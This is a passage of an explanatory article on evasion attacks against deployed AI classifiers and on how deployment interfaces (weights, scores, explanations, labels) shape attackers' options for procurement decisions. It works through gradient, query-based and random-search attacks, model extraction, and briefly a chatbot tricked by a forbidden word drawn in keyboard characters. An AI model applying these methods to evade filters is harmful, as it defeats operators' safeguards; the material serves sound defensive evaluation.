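# Deployment interfaces, the evasion attacks they allow, and secure AI procurement

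## What an interface reveals and what an evasion attack needs

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a working AI system give a wrong or forbidden result. For example, a spammer misspells a word and the filter lets the message through, or a fraudster shows a face-recognition camera somebody else's photograph. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, limits evasion to attacks on a system in operation that neither contaminate the training data nor modify the model. Corrupting the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

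The work an evasion attack takes depends on what the attacker can find out. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate a change to the input that works, while one who can only send inputs and watch the results has to search for it, which takes time and money and may attract attention. A system's deployment interface is the set of channels through which it takes inputs and reveals information about its model. Some are obvious, such as a web service that returns a confidence value, but others were never planned as interfaces, such as a log file or an email header. A purchase decision determines much of the interface. The vendor sells the system, the deployer operates it and the buyer pays for it. A buyer who is also the deployer inherits whatever the product exposes.

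The problem predates modern neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite work from 2004 on spam filters, and two groups that in 2013 independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks. They also record attacks outside the laboratory, and these have often been cruder than what a capable attacker could compute. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. Those attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

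### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the model, x the input, c(x) the correct answer for x and δ the attacker's change. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and distinguishes two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular answer ŷ that the attacker has chosen.

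- Untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- Targeted: f(x + δ) = ŷ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. The maximum norm counts only the feature that changed most, while the Euclidean norm combines all the changes. For photographs, a common choice is the maximum norm with ε = 8/255, which means that no colour value may shift by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used this budget in their experiments in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*.

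To turn the goal into something a computer can work on, the attacker uses a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. The untargeted attack then becomes:

maximise L(f(x + δ), c(x)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The targeted attack minimises L(f(x + δ), ŷ) under the same bound. Some attackers instead fix the wrong answer and look for the smallest δ that produces it. In the loss, f must denote the model's numerical scores, because a label alone does not change gradually. An attacker who has the weights can use the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Other attackers have to estimate that direction or use methods that do not need it.

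A classifier with three features is small enough to work by hand. It computes

s = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.3c − 0.02

and flags the input when s is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) the score is 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.40, so the classifier flags it. The attacker wants s at zero or below. With only two possible answers, the targeted and untargeted goals coincide. Suppose the budget is 0.1 under the maximum norm. The best the attacker can do is lower a and c by 0.1 each and raise b by 0.1, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and a score of 0.24. The attack fails, and no other change within that budget would do better. Working this out took the signs of the three weights, which an outsider may not have.

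The budget is easiest to state for images. Malware must still run after the attacker alters it, and a sentence must keep its meaning, so a change with a small ‖δ‖ may be useless and one with a large ‖δ‖ may be a good attack. Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word in plain English but complied when the attacker drew the word in keyboard characters, which left the meaning of the request unchanged. NIST calls attacks on chatbots "direct prompting" and uses "evasion" only for systems that classify or predict, but in both cases the attacker alters the input, leaves the model alone and obtains a result that the operator wanted to prevent.

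### Capability and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker by what he can do and what he knows. Four of their six capabilities concern how developers build the model: training data control, model control (over the parameters), source code control, and "label limit", which marks attackers who cannot choose the labels of training examples. The two that matter for evasion are testing data control, the ability to alter the inputs that a deployed model processes, and query access, the ability to send inputs and observe results. Every evasion attack needs testing data control, but many work without query access.

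NIST classifies attackers by three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A black-box attacker starts with little or no knowledge of the system and uses the same interfaces as ordinary customers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Much of the literature uses "white-box" more loosely to mean full access to the weights and architecture, which anyone who downloads an openly released model has.

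An attacker who can read a deployed model's weights but not overwrite them lacks model control in NIST's sense, yet can still compute evasive inputs at leisure. The developer's choice between publishing the weights and hosting the model behind a service therefore greatly affects what an attacker can do, as Vassilev and colleagues note for general-purpose models.

NIST's term "query access" covers any answer the model gives, whether a label or a confidence value, which makes it too broad for estimating how hard an attack is. A score interface returns confidence values for some or all of the possible answers, while a label-only interface returns just the decision. Attackers using either interface count as black-box, but their success rates can differ widely. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack they considered succeeded about 20% of the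 time, while attacks that received every score almost always succeeded.

### Four axes

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attackers along four axes instead of one.

| Axis | Categories, from least to most helpful to the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | None; interactive | None: malware aimed at a machine whose scanner the attacker cannot try out |
| Content of each answer | Label only; scores for the top few answers; scores for all answers | Label only: a face-matching tool that returns match or no match |
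| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's training distribution; partial; complete | Partial: the developer trained partly on public datasets |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model; enough | Too little: a few face photographs taken under the same conditions as the training set |

Interactive access varies widely. An attacker's query budget is the number of inputs they can send, which is capped by rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion. Some deployers add stateful detection, which looks for attack patterns across a sequence of queries. At the other extreme, Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor. The parameters stay secret, but nobody limits or monitors the queries.

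The two data axes matter because an attacker who cannot query the target can prepare an attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in to which he has full access, and then use it on the target. This is called a transfer attack. The attacker can train the surrogate if he has enough data of the right kind, and he may need no data at all if a suitable pretrained model is already on the internet. Suya and colleagues treat such models as a sub-axis and classify an attack that uses one by how closely the model's training data resembles the target's.

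The categories combine in 24 ways, and Suya and colleagues found published attacks for only 12 of them. They found none for attackers who have plenty of data that resembles the target's only in part or not at all. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can collect roughly similar pictures from the web. Buyers can't assume that a combination with no published attack is safe, because an attacker with extra information can always ignore it and run a method that needs less.

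### The two questions inside "black-box"

The taxonomy still leaves out some system outputs, such as the explanations that many products supply with each decision. An explanation may be a list of the features that counted most or a heat map over an image. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, examine 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, and find "black-box" applied both to services that return only a label and to services that return the model's full gradient at the caller's input. They split the term into model knowledge, which is what the attacker knows of the parameters, architecture and training data, and interface disclosure, which is what the deployed system returns.

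The three-feature classifier shows why the split matters. Suppose the vendor keeps the formula secret but offers the gradient of s as an explanation of each decision. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, here (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), so one explanation reveals all three weights. If the service also returns the score of 0.40, the attacker can subtract the sum of the weighted features, 0.42, to get the constant, −0.02. An attacker who started with no knowledge of the model now has all of it. This is a simple case of model extraction, which means recovering a model's parameters, or training a close copy, from its answers to queries.

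| What the attacker has | What it yields for the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|
| Full access | The whole formula, without a query |
| Score and gradient explanation | 0.40 and (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), hence the whole formula after one query |
| Score interface | 0.40 |
| Label-only interface | "Flagged" |
| No query access | Nothing |

Oksuz and colleagues study privacy attacks and model extraction and exclude ordinary adversarial examples, so their findings do not measure how often evasion succeeds. The distinction still applies to evasion, because an evasion attacker most wants the gradient, and an extracted copy of the model makes an excellent surrogate.

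They also describe how attackers obtain explanations, which is useful to a buyer. The service may return one in reply to the attacker's own query, and switching off the explanation feature closes only this route. The attacker may also reconstruct an explanation from plain predictions, or obtain a report that the service produced for another person, who then shared it or lost it in a breach. Some attackers have the kind of privileged access developers use for debugging, and some vendors release a simplified model of the whole system as a guide to its behaviour.

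### Who sees the answer

A system rarely shows everyone the same information. Oksuz and colleagues ask analysts to name three roles separately: the caller who sends the query, the person whose data the query concerns, and the adversary. In a purchased system, the caller usually works for the buyer and the adversary is usually someone else. A confidence score on a caseworker's screen is part of the deployment interface, but it helps an outside adversary only if the adversary learns it.

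Eykholt and colleagues make this point about much of the research literature. Their main example is a published attack on a hospital's detector for improper access to patient records, in which the attacker is a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the detector. They object that IT staff would run such a detector, that clinicians would not see its outputs, and that a nurse who asked for access would arouse suspicion. The data requirement looks just as hard to meet, since 30% of one week's access log is 24,749 requests and a physician who sees 20 patients a day observes about 140 in a week. The second figure is a rough estimate that assumes one request per patient and nothing learned from colleagues, but the first is more than 170 times larger.

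Outputs meant for staff can reach outsiders. Eykholt and colleagues also describe how researchers found that the email-security company Proofpoint was attaching its model's outputs to the headers of the messages it scanned, which made the headers a score interface. The researchers sent a large number of emails, collected the outputs, trained a proxy model on them and used it to design messages that evaded the real detector. At Clearview AI, which supplies facial recognition to police forces, a misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials that an attacker could have used to download information about the model.

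MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes these routes in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *AI Model Access* describes levels of access ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access only to the physical place where the system collects its data. An attacker may use different levels at different stages. *AI-Enabled Product or Service* covers someone who uses a product that contains a model and learns about the model's outputs from logs or metadata.

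Even a system that returns nothing to outsiders may reveal its decisions through the actions that follow. An intruder whose malware stops contacting its server can guess that a scanner caught it. An applicant who is asked for more documents can guess that a model flagged the application. This feedback is slow, and it is noisy because a human reviewer or an unrelated rule may have produced the outcome. It still amounts to a label-only interface with a small query budget, so deployers should check whether the system's actions are visible from outside before assuming that attackers have no query access.

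### An image filter for counterfeit goods

A public body that wants to buy a filter to screen photographs in online shops for counterfeit goods would be both buyer and deployer. The attackers would be sellers of counterfeits, who have testing data control from the start because they take and upload the photographs. If the filter returns only "counterfeit" or "genuine", any wrong answer on a fake handbag helps the seller. If it also sorts fakes by brand, the seller needs a targeted attack, because a fake assigned to the wrong brand is still flagged as counterfeit. A rival might also try to get a competitor's genuine goods flagged.

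Vendors make four offers:

- a hosted service that returns a confidence score for each photograph
- a hosted service that returns only the decision
- an app that inspectors download, with the model inside it
- a product that the vendor has fine-tuned, that is, adapted by further training, from a model anybody can download

The app resembles one that Eykholt and colleagues describe in a case from China. In 2018, two fraudsters used a customised phone to bypass the camera and feed fake faces directly to a facial recognition app. They didn't have the model's weights, but the app apparently let them try as often as they liked. The fine-tuned product raises a different concern because it is built on a public model. According to MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, systems that rely on the same model share its vulnerabilities, so a seller could practise on the public model without contacting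 the vendor.

An attacker's options against the two hosted services depend largely on who can open an account, which the product descriptions omit. If the vendor sells the same filter to any online shop, a seller of counterfeits can become a customer and test photographs before listing anything. If only the public body has an account, the seller can only watch which listings disappear.

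## Full access to the model's weights

A seller of counterfeits who has a copy of the image filter can run it on his own computer, without an account with the vendor. He can work out a change to his photograph that gets it past the filter, then upload only the finished picture. Rate limits and stateful detection do not stop him, because the deployer never sees the failed attempts.

The attacker calculates the gradient with backpropagation, the same procedure developers use to train neural networks. In training, backpropagation works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and the developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each input value. The result is the gradient ∇L(x), a list with one number per input value. Earlier evasion research had covered only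 simpler models, but *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used gradients this way against neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier. It found that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade.

### The one-step sign method

For a very small change δ, the loss moves almost in a straight line:

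L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, where g = ∇L(x)

Under the maximum norm, the attacker may move every input value by up to ε, and using the full allowance on one value leaves just as much for the others. He therefore raises a value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation per input. The method raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, where ε is the size of the change to each input value.

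The three-feature classifier, s = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.3c − 0.02, is linear, so its gradient is its weights and the attack needs no approximation. To lower the score, the attacker moves each value against the sign of its weight. With a budget of 0.3, he changes the input from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) without sending any queries. The score falls by 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, from 0.40 to −0.08, and the classifier lets the input through. The smallest budget that would have worked is 0.40 / 1.6 = 0.25, which is why a budget of 0.1 failed.

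An outsider who knew the budget but not the weights could move each of the three values up or down by 0.3, which gives eight combinations. Only one works, because the next best lowers the score by 0.30, which is not enough. Random guessing becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, because changes that lower the score and changes that raise it tend to cancel out.

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change each input less when there are more inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that changing each of n inputs by at most ε can shift the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the small classifier had that many instead of three, with the same average weight and starting score, the budget needed would drop from 0.25 to about 0.00024, which is about a sixteenth of one step on the 0-to-255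 colour scale. A trained classifier with that many inputs would usually have smaller weights, so the real drop would be smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (no ink) to 1 and a budget of 0.25. People can still read digits altered this much. A linear classifier trained to tell threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a deployer could not have caught these attacks by rejecting uncertain answers.

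### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. It measured how networks behave between an ordinary input and its altered version, and found more departures from linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sign method often works anyway, but a gradient calculated at the starting point can be misleading further away.

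A classifier with one input, x, and score s = 4(x − 0.4)² − 0.02 shows the problem. Suppose x starts at 0.5 and the attack has a budget of 0.3. The score is 0.02, so the classifier flags the input. The slope is positive, so the sign method lowers x by the full 0.3 to 0.2. This overshoots the minimum at 0.4 and raises the score to 0.14. A step of 0.05 would have brought x to 0.45 and the score to −0.01, which is low enough to evade the classifier.

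Projected gradient descent takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for testing defences. In their notation, S is the set of allowed changes, α is the step size and Π is the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where Π returns the nearest point in x + S

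1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the best result.

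On the three-feature classifier, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the score falls from 0.40 to 0.24, 0.08 and then −0.08 in three steps. A fourth step would exceed the budget, so the projection undoes it.

A neural network's loss has many peaks, so an attack might get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks of very similar height. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that rare, much higher peaks might exist.

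The projection can also enforce limits other than distance. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker can add content to a malicious PDF file but can't feasibly remove it, so some features can only increase. If the values in the three-feature classifier could only rise, up to a maximum of 1, only raising b would help the attacker. Raising b by 0.3 lowers the score to 0.25, and raising it to 1 lowers the score to exactly zero. That input barely gets through, and the deployer could catch it by lowering the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore advise designers to expect attackers to push the score as low as they can instead of stopping at the boundary.

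### How the best image classifiers hold up

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed δ ]

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct answer. The attack solves the inner problem and training solves the outer one. Training this way takes a lot of compute because the developer has to generate attacks throughout, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this as an obstacle to using the method on larger models and datasets. Random noise is a poor substitute for these attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on noise of the same size as the attack, the error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 91%. Training on the attack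 itself reduced it to 17.9%.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of defended models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two refined versions of projected gradient descent. The ranking excludes most defences that only hide the gradient. The figures below are from April 2026 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from May 2026 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

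| Dataset and budget (maximum norm) | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |

The ranking has changed little in recent years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) names the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Bunzel observed in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) that the newest model dated from 2024. Models have improved considerably over the longer run. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, and RobustBench now lists a model from their paper at 44.04%.

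The zeros for ordinary training are typical. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without robust training below 10% accuracy. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough for the attacks to be easy to detect. A deployer with a separate detector might therefore do better than these numbers suggest, at least until the attacker accounts for the detector.

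For the best CIFAR-10 model, the attack succeeds on about 21% of the images that the model would otherwise classify correctly. At that rate, a seller with five photographs of the same handbag would have about a 70% chance that the attack works on at least one, if the photographs were independent, which they probably aren't. With the weights, he can test them on his own computer to find out which one works. Evaluators want full access because the same kind of testing shows them the worst case.

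Some published robustness scores fell when evaluators tried further attacks. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its unusual design reduced the score to 73.10%. Another model dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added attacks prepared on a related model. Bunzel still gives the 75.28% figure and calls that model the most robust, so buyers may see both numbers.

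A score also applies only to the kind of change tested. Croce and colleagues list one CIFAR-10 model with a score of 83.68% against changes with a Euclidean size of up to 0.5. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested what appears to be the same model against an attacker who could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels by any amount, and several attacks cut its score to roughly 10%. A model trained against such pixel changes kept more than 30%. A seller of counterfeits can use whichever kind of change works, including a sticker or a crop that neither test covers.

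Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The table understates this gap on CIFAR-10, at about one percentage point, because its ordinary model is an old one and the best reach 99.5%. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. On average, the robust models were 12.0 points less accurate than the best undefended ones and 7.6 points less accurate than those with the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. If most sellers are honest, a robust filter could therefore flag many more genuine goods by mistake.

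### How attackers get the weights

Three kinds of deployment can give an attacker full access:

- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download them, and attacks prepared on one often carry over to products fine-tuned from it.
- **Copies on the customer's premises.** The customer's staff, its contractors and anyone who breaks into its network may be able to copy the file. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.
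- **Models inside apps and devices.** Everyone who installs the product receives a copy. Encryption makes extraction harder, but the device has to decrypt the model in order to run it, so a determined owner may be able to read it from memory.

Apple's NeuralHash belongs to the last group. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child abuse images. A neural network on the phone, NeuralHash, would turn each photograph into a 96-bit code, or hash, designed to stay the same when the picture was resized or recompressed. Later that month a developer found a version of the network in software already on iPhones and published instructions for extracting it. Within a day, others used the extracted copy to construct an image with the same hash as a completely different one.

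Apple responded that this was not the final version and that its servers would check matches with a second, secret hash. That check could have exposed innocent pictures that somebody had altered to trigger a match. It would not have helped against evasion, because the servers would have applied it only to photographs whose first hash matched.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) then used the extracted network's gradients to make slight changes to images that either forced or prevented a match. They also found that standard image edits could change the hash, so some evasion was possible without the weights. Extraction mattered more for forging matches, where the attacker has to produce one particular hash, and for keeping the changes hard to see. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

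### Models in a secure enclave

A vendor can try to keep the weights secret on a machine it does not control by running the model in a secure enclave. Suya and colleagues give Intel SGX, a feature of some Intel processors, as an example. The machine's owner can't read the enclave's memory and so can't backpropagate through the model, but can query it as fast as the hardware allows.

An attacker can often estimate the gradient from queries alone. If the enclave returns scores, the attacker can raise feature a in the three-feature classifier by 0.01, see the score go up by 0.008, and conclude that the weight is 0.8. Finding the whole gradient this way takes one query for the original input and one for each feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it takes 150,529 queries to find the gradient at a single point. A hosted service would probably notice or charge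 for that many, but an enclave that handled 100 images a second would finish in about 25 minutes. Other methods need fewer queries.

If the enclave returns only labels, the attack takes longer, but the attacker can make far more than the 10,000 queries that Suya and colleagues allowed. The vendor could build a query limit into the sealed code, though the limit would need a counter that the machine's owner could not reset. If the enclave leaks the weights, the attacker has full access again.

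### Why released weights cannot be recalled

When a vendor hosts a model, it can withdraw a vulnerable version for everyone at once. Once other people have the weights, each copy works without the vendor, and anyone with a copy can duplicate it perfectly. A licence can forbid further use and a court can order a website to remove the file, but neither deletes the copies on private computers, and the vendor can't update those copies remotely.

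The deployer can still replace the filter with a retrained model. The seller's copy then no longer matches the model in use and becomes a surrogate, which makes his attacks less reliable. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, attacks computed on the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on a larger, adversarially trained network, compared with 89.4% on the original. Replacement is harder when the model runs in an app or on a device, because every user has to install the new version, and the attacker can extract the new model from it.

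## Interfaces that return confidence scores or explanations

If a hosted image filter returns a confidence score, a seller of counterfeits with an account can use the score to evade the filter without access to the model's gradients. He alters a photograph slightly, sends it again and checks whether the score went up or down. This works given enough queries, and much of the research on score interfaces has gone into reducing how many are needed.

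### Recovering the small classifier

The three-feature classifier has four unknowns: the three weights and the constant. Each score gives the attacker one linear equation, so four scores are enough if the inputs are in general position, which here means that no single plane contains all four. The inputs can look quite ordinary:

| Query | Input (a, b, c) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.40 |
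| 2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.38 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.59 |

Subtracting the first query from each of the others removes the constant:

- 0.1w₁ + 0.2w₂ = −0.02
- 0.2w₂ + 0.2w₃ = −0.04
- 0.2w₁ + 0.1w₃ = 0.19

The only solution is w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = −0.5 and w₃ = 0.3, and the first score then gives the constant, −0.02. The attacker can work out the evasive input (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) just as someone with full access would. If his fourth query had been the point halfway between the first two inputs, he would have learned nothing new, because its score of 0.39 is the average of their scores.

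Many services convert the score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns 0.40 into 0.599. The attacker can reverse this with s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so four queries still suffice unless the service rounds its answers. Recovering a linear classifier with n features takes n + 1 queries.

### Finite differences

The gradient of a neural network changes from one input to the next, so the attacker has to estimate it at the current image and again after every step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with symmetric differences:

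gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ picks out the i-th input value and h is a small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. The method takes two queries per input value. Moving each value in only one direction, as an attacker might with a model in an enclave, takes about half as many queries but is less accurate. For example, the curved classifier s = 4(x − 0.4)² − 0.02 has a slope of 0.8 at x = 0.5. With h = 0.01, the one-sided estimate is 0.84 and the symmetric one is 0.80.

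The attacker must also build the loss from what the service returns. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues took the logarithm of the correct answer's score and subtracted the logarithm of the highest other score. The model gives a wrong answer once this difference falls below zero. They used logarithms because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all the confidence to one answer, which obscures changes in the other scores.

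For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, estimating one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. Ten steps of projected gradient descent would take more than three million. Chen and colleagues attacked a network that used larger images and would have needed 536,406 queries per gradient, so they estimated the slope for only 128 values at a time and updated those. They also searched for a coarse change of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarged it to fit the photograph.

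On 150 photographs from ImageNet, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time with at most 384,000 queries per photograph, counting two queries for each slope estimate. A white-box attack succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large. In a much harder targeted test, the black-box attack took about 3.9 million queries, by the same count, to make the network label a bagel as a grand piano.

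These counts, and those for the next two methods, come from papers published from 2017 to 2019 and the image classifiers of that time. They show how quickly the number of queries needed fell, but they do not predict how many an attack on a current product would need.

### Random directions

Instead of testing values separately, the attacker can change them all at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a method called natural evolution strategies:

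g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)]

Each direction uᵢ is a list of random numbers with one number per input value, σ sets the size of the trial change, and n is the number of directions. The estimate shifts towards uᵢ if the loss rises along uᵢ, and away from uᵢ if the loss falls.

The three-feature classifier shows why a rough estimate may be good enough. The input is again (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), with σ = 0.1, and for simplicity each component of a direction is either 1 or −1.

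1. The direction (1, −1, −1) gives scores of 0.50 and 0.30. The difference divided by 2σ is 1.0, so the first estimate is (1, −1, −1).
2. The direction (1, −1, 1) gives 0.56 and 0.24, which makes 1.6, so the second estimate is (1.6, −1.6, 1.6).
3. The average of the two is (1.3, −1.3, 0.3).

The true weights are (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). The estimate has two of the sizes wrong but all three signs right, which is enough because the sign method uses only the signs. The attacker used four queries, whereas symmetric differences would have taken six. He was lucky with this pair of directions. After the first direction alone, he would have had the wrong sign for c, and an attack with a budget of 0.3 would have lowered the score only to 0.10.

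The reduction in queries is much larger for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 trial images to estimate the gradient before each step of projected gradient descent. Each estimate was poor, but the progress from hundreds of steps added up. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target and a maximum-norm limit of 0.05, which is nearly 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of what a single full gradient would have taken on that network.

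Some services return scores only for the most likely answers, and the attacker's chosen answer is rarely among them at the start. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting with a photograph of the target, such as a dog, and gradually blending in the photograph they wanted to disguise while keeping "dog" among the returned answers. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries, even when the service returned only the top answer and its score.

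### Random search

The attacker can also give up on the gradient, make random changes and keep the ones that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, measured progress by the margin, the correct answer's score minus the highest other score:

L = f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′), over all answers k other than y

The attack works as follows:

1. Cover the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full budget ε at random.
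2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, shift the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original.
3. Send the result. If the margin fell, keep the square, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the margin is below zero, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, which is about 50 by 50 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224.

The same idea works on the three-feature classifier with a budget of 0.3. The attacker starts by raising all three values, which gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.7) and a score of 0.58. Lowering a instead of raising it reduces the score to 0.10, so he keeps that change. Lowering b, which cannot go below zero, raises the score to 0.35, so he discards that change. Lowering c reduces the score to −0.08, and the input passes. The attack takes four queries and does not require him to estimate any weights.

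Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs against three networks, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages and medians include only successful attacks.

| Network | Attacks that failed | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 query means the opening stripes alone usually fooled VGG-16. Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients, averaged 727 queries on ResNet-50. These attacks were untargeted, so their query counts aren't comparable with the 11,550 queries for a chosen wrong answer.

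Much of the improvement comes from changing pixels in squares. Changing the same number of scattered pixels independently raised the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 73 to 401. These networks examine an image in small patches, and a square covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area.

Suya and colleagues find that gradient-free attacks such as this one tend to work better when the budget is fixed, especially under the maximum norm. Attacks that estimate gradients work better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Gradient-free attacks also work on models that have no useful gradient.

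For the same reason, a vendor gains little by hiding the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a defence called clean logit pairing, which others had already broken. White-box projected gradient descent from a single starting point reduced the classifier's accuracy to 62.4%, and it needed 10,000 starting points to reduce it to 4.1%. One run of Square Attack reduced it to 6.1%. AutoAttack, the test used for the RobustBench ranking, includes Square Attack.

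Adversarial training is a much better defense. An adversarially trained digit classifier kept 88.25% accuracy against Square Attack, which used up to a million queries per digit. That is almost the same as its 88.13% accuracy against the best white-box attack.

### From local models to cloud services

Apart from one demonstration on a live service, all these results come from models on the researchers' own computers. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, a paper they have since updated, argue that such tests exaggerate the threat to cloud services. Someone attacking a service uploads an image file, and the service decodes and resizes it before the network processes it. Most researchers skipped these stages and altered the numbers that enter the network directly. Wu and colleagues found this shortcut in several widely used attacks, including Bandits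 and Square Attack, and in papers as recent as 2025. It helps the attacker in three ways:

- **Encoding.** Services usually accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include part of the attacker's change.
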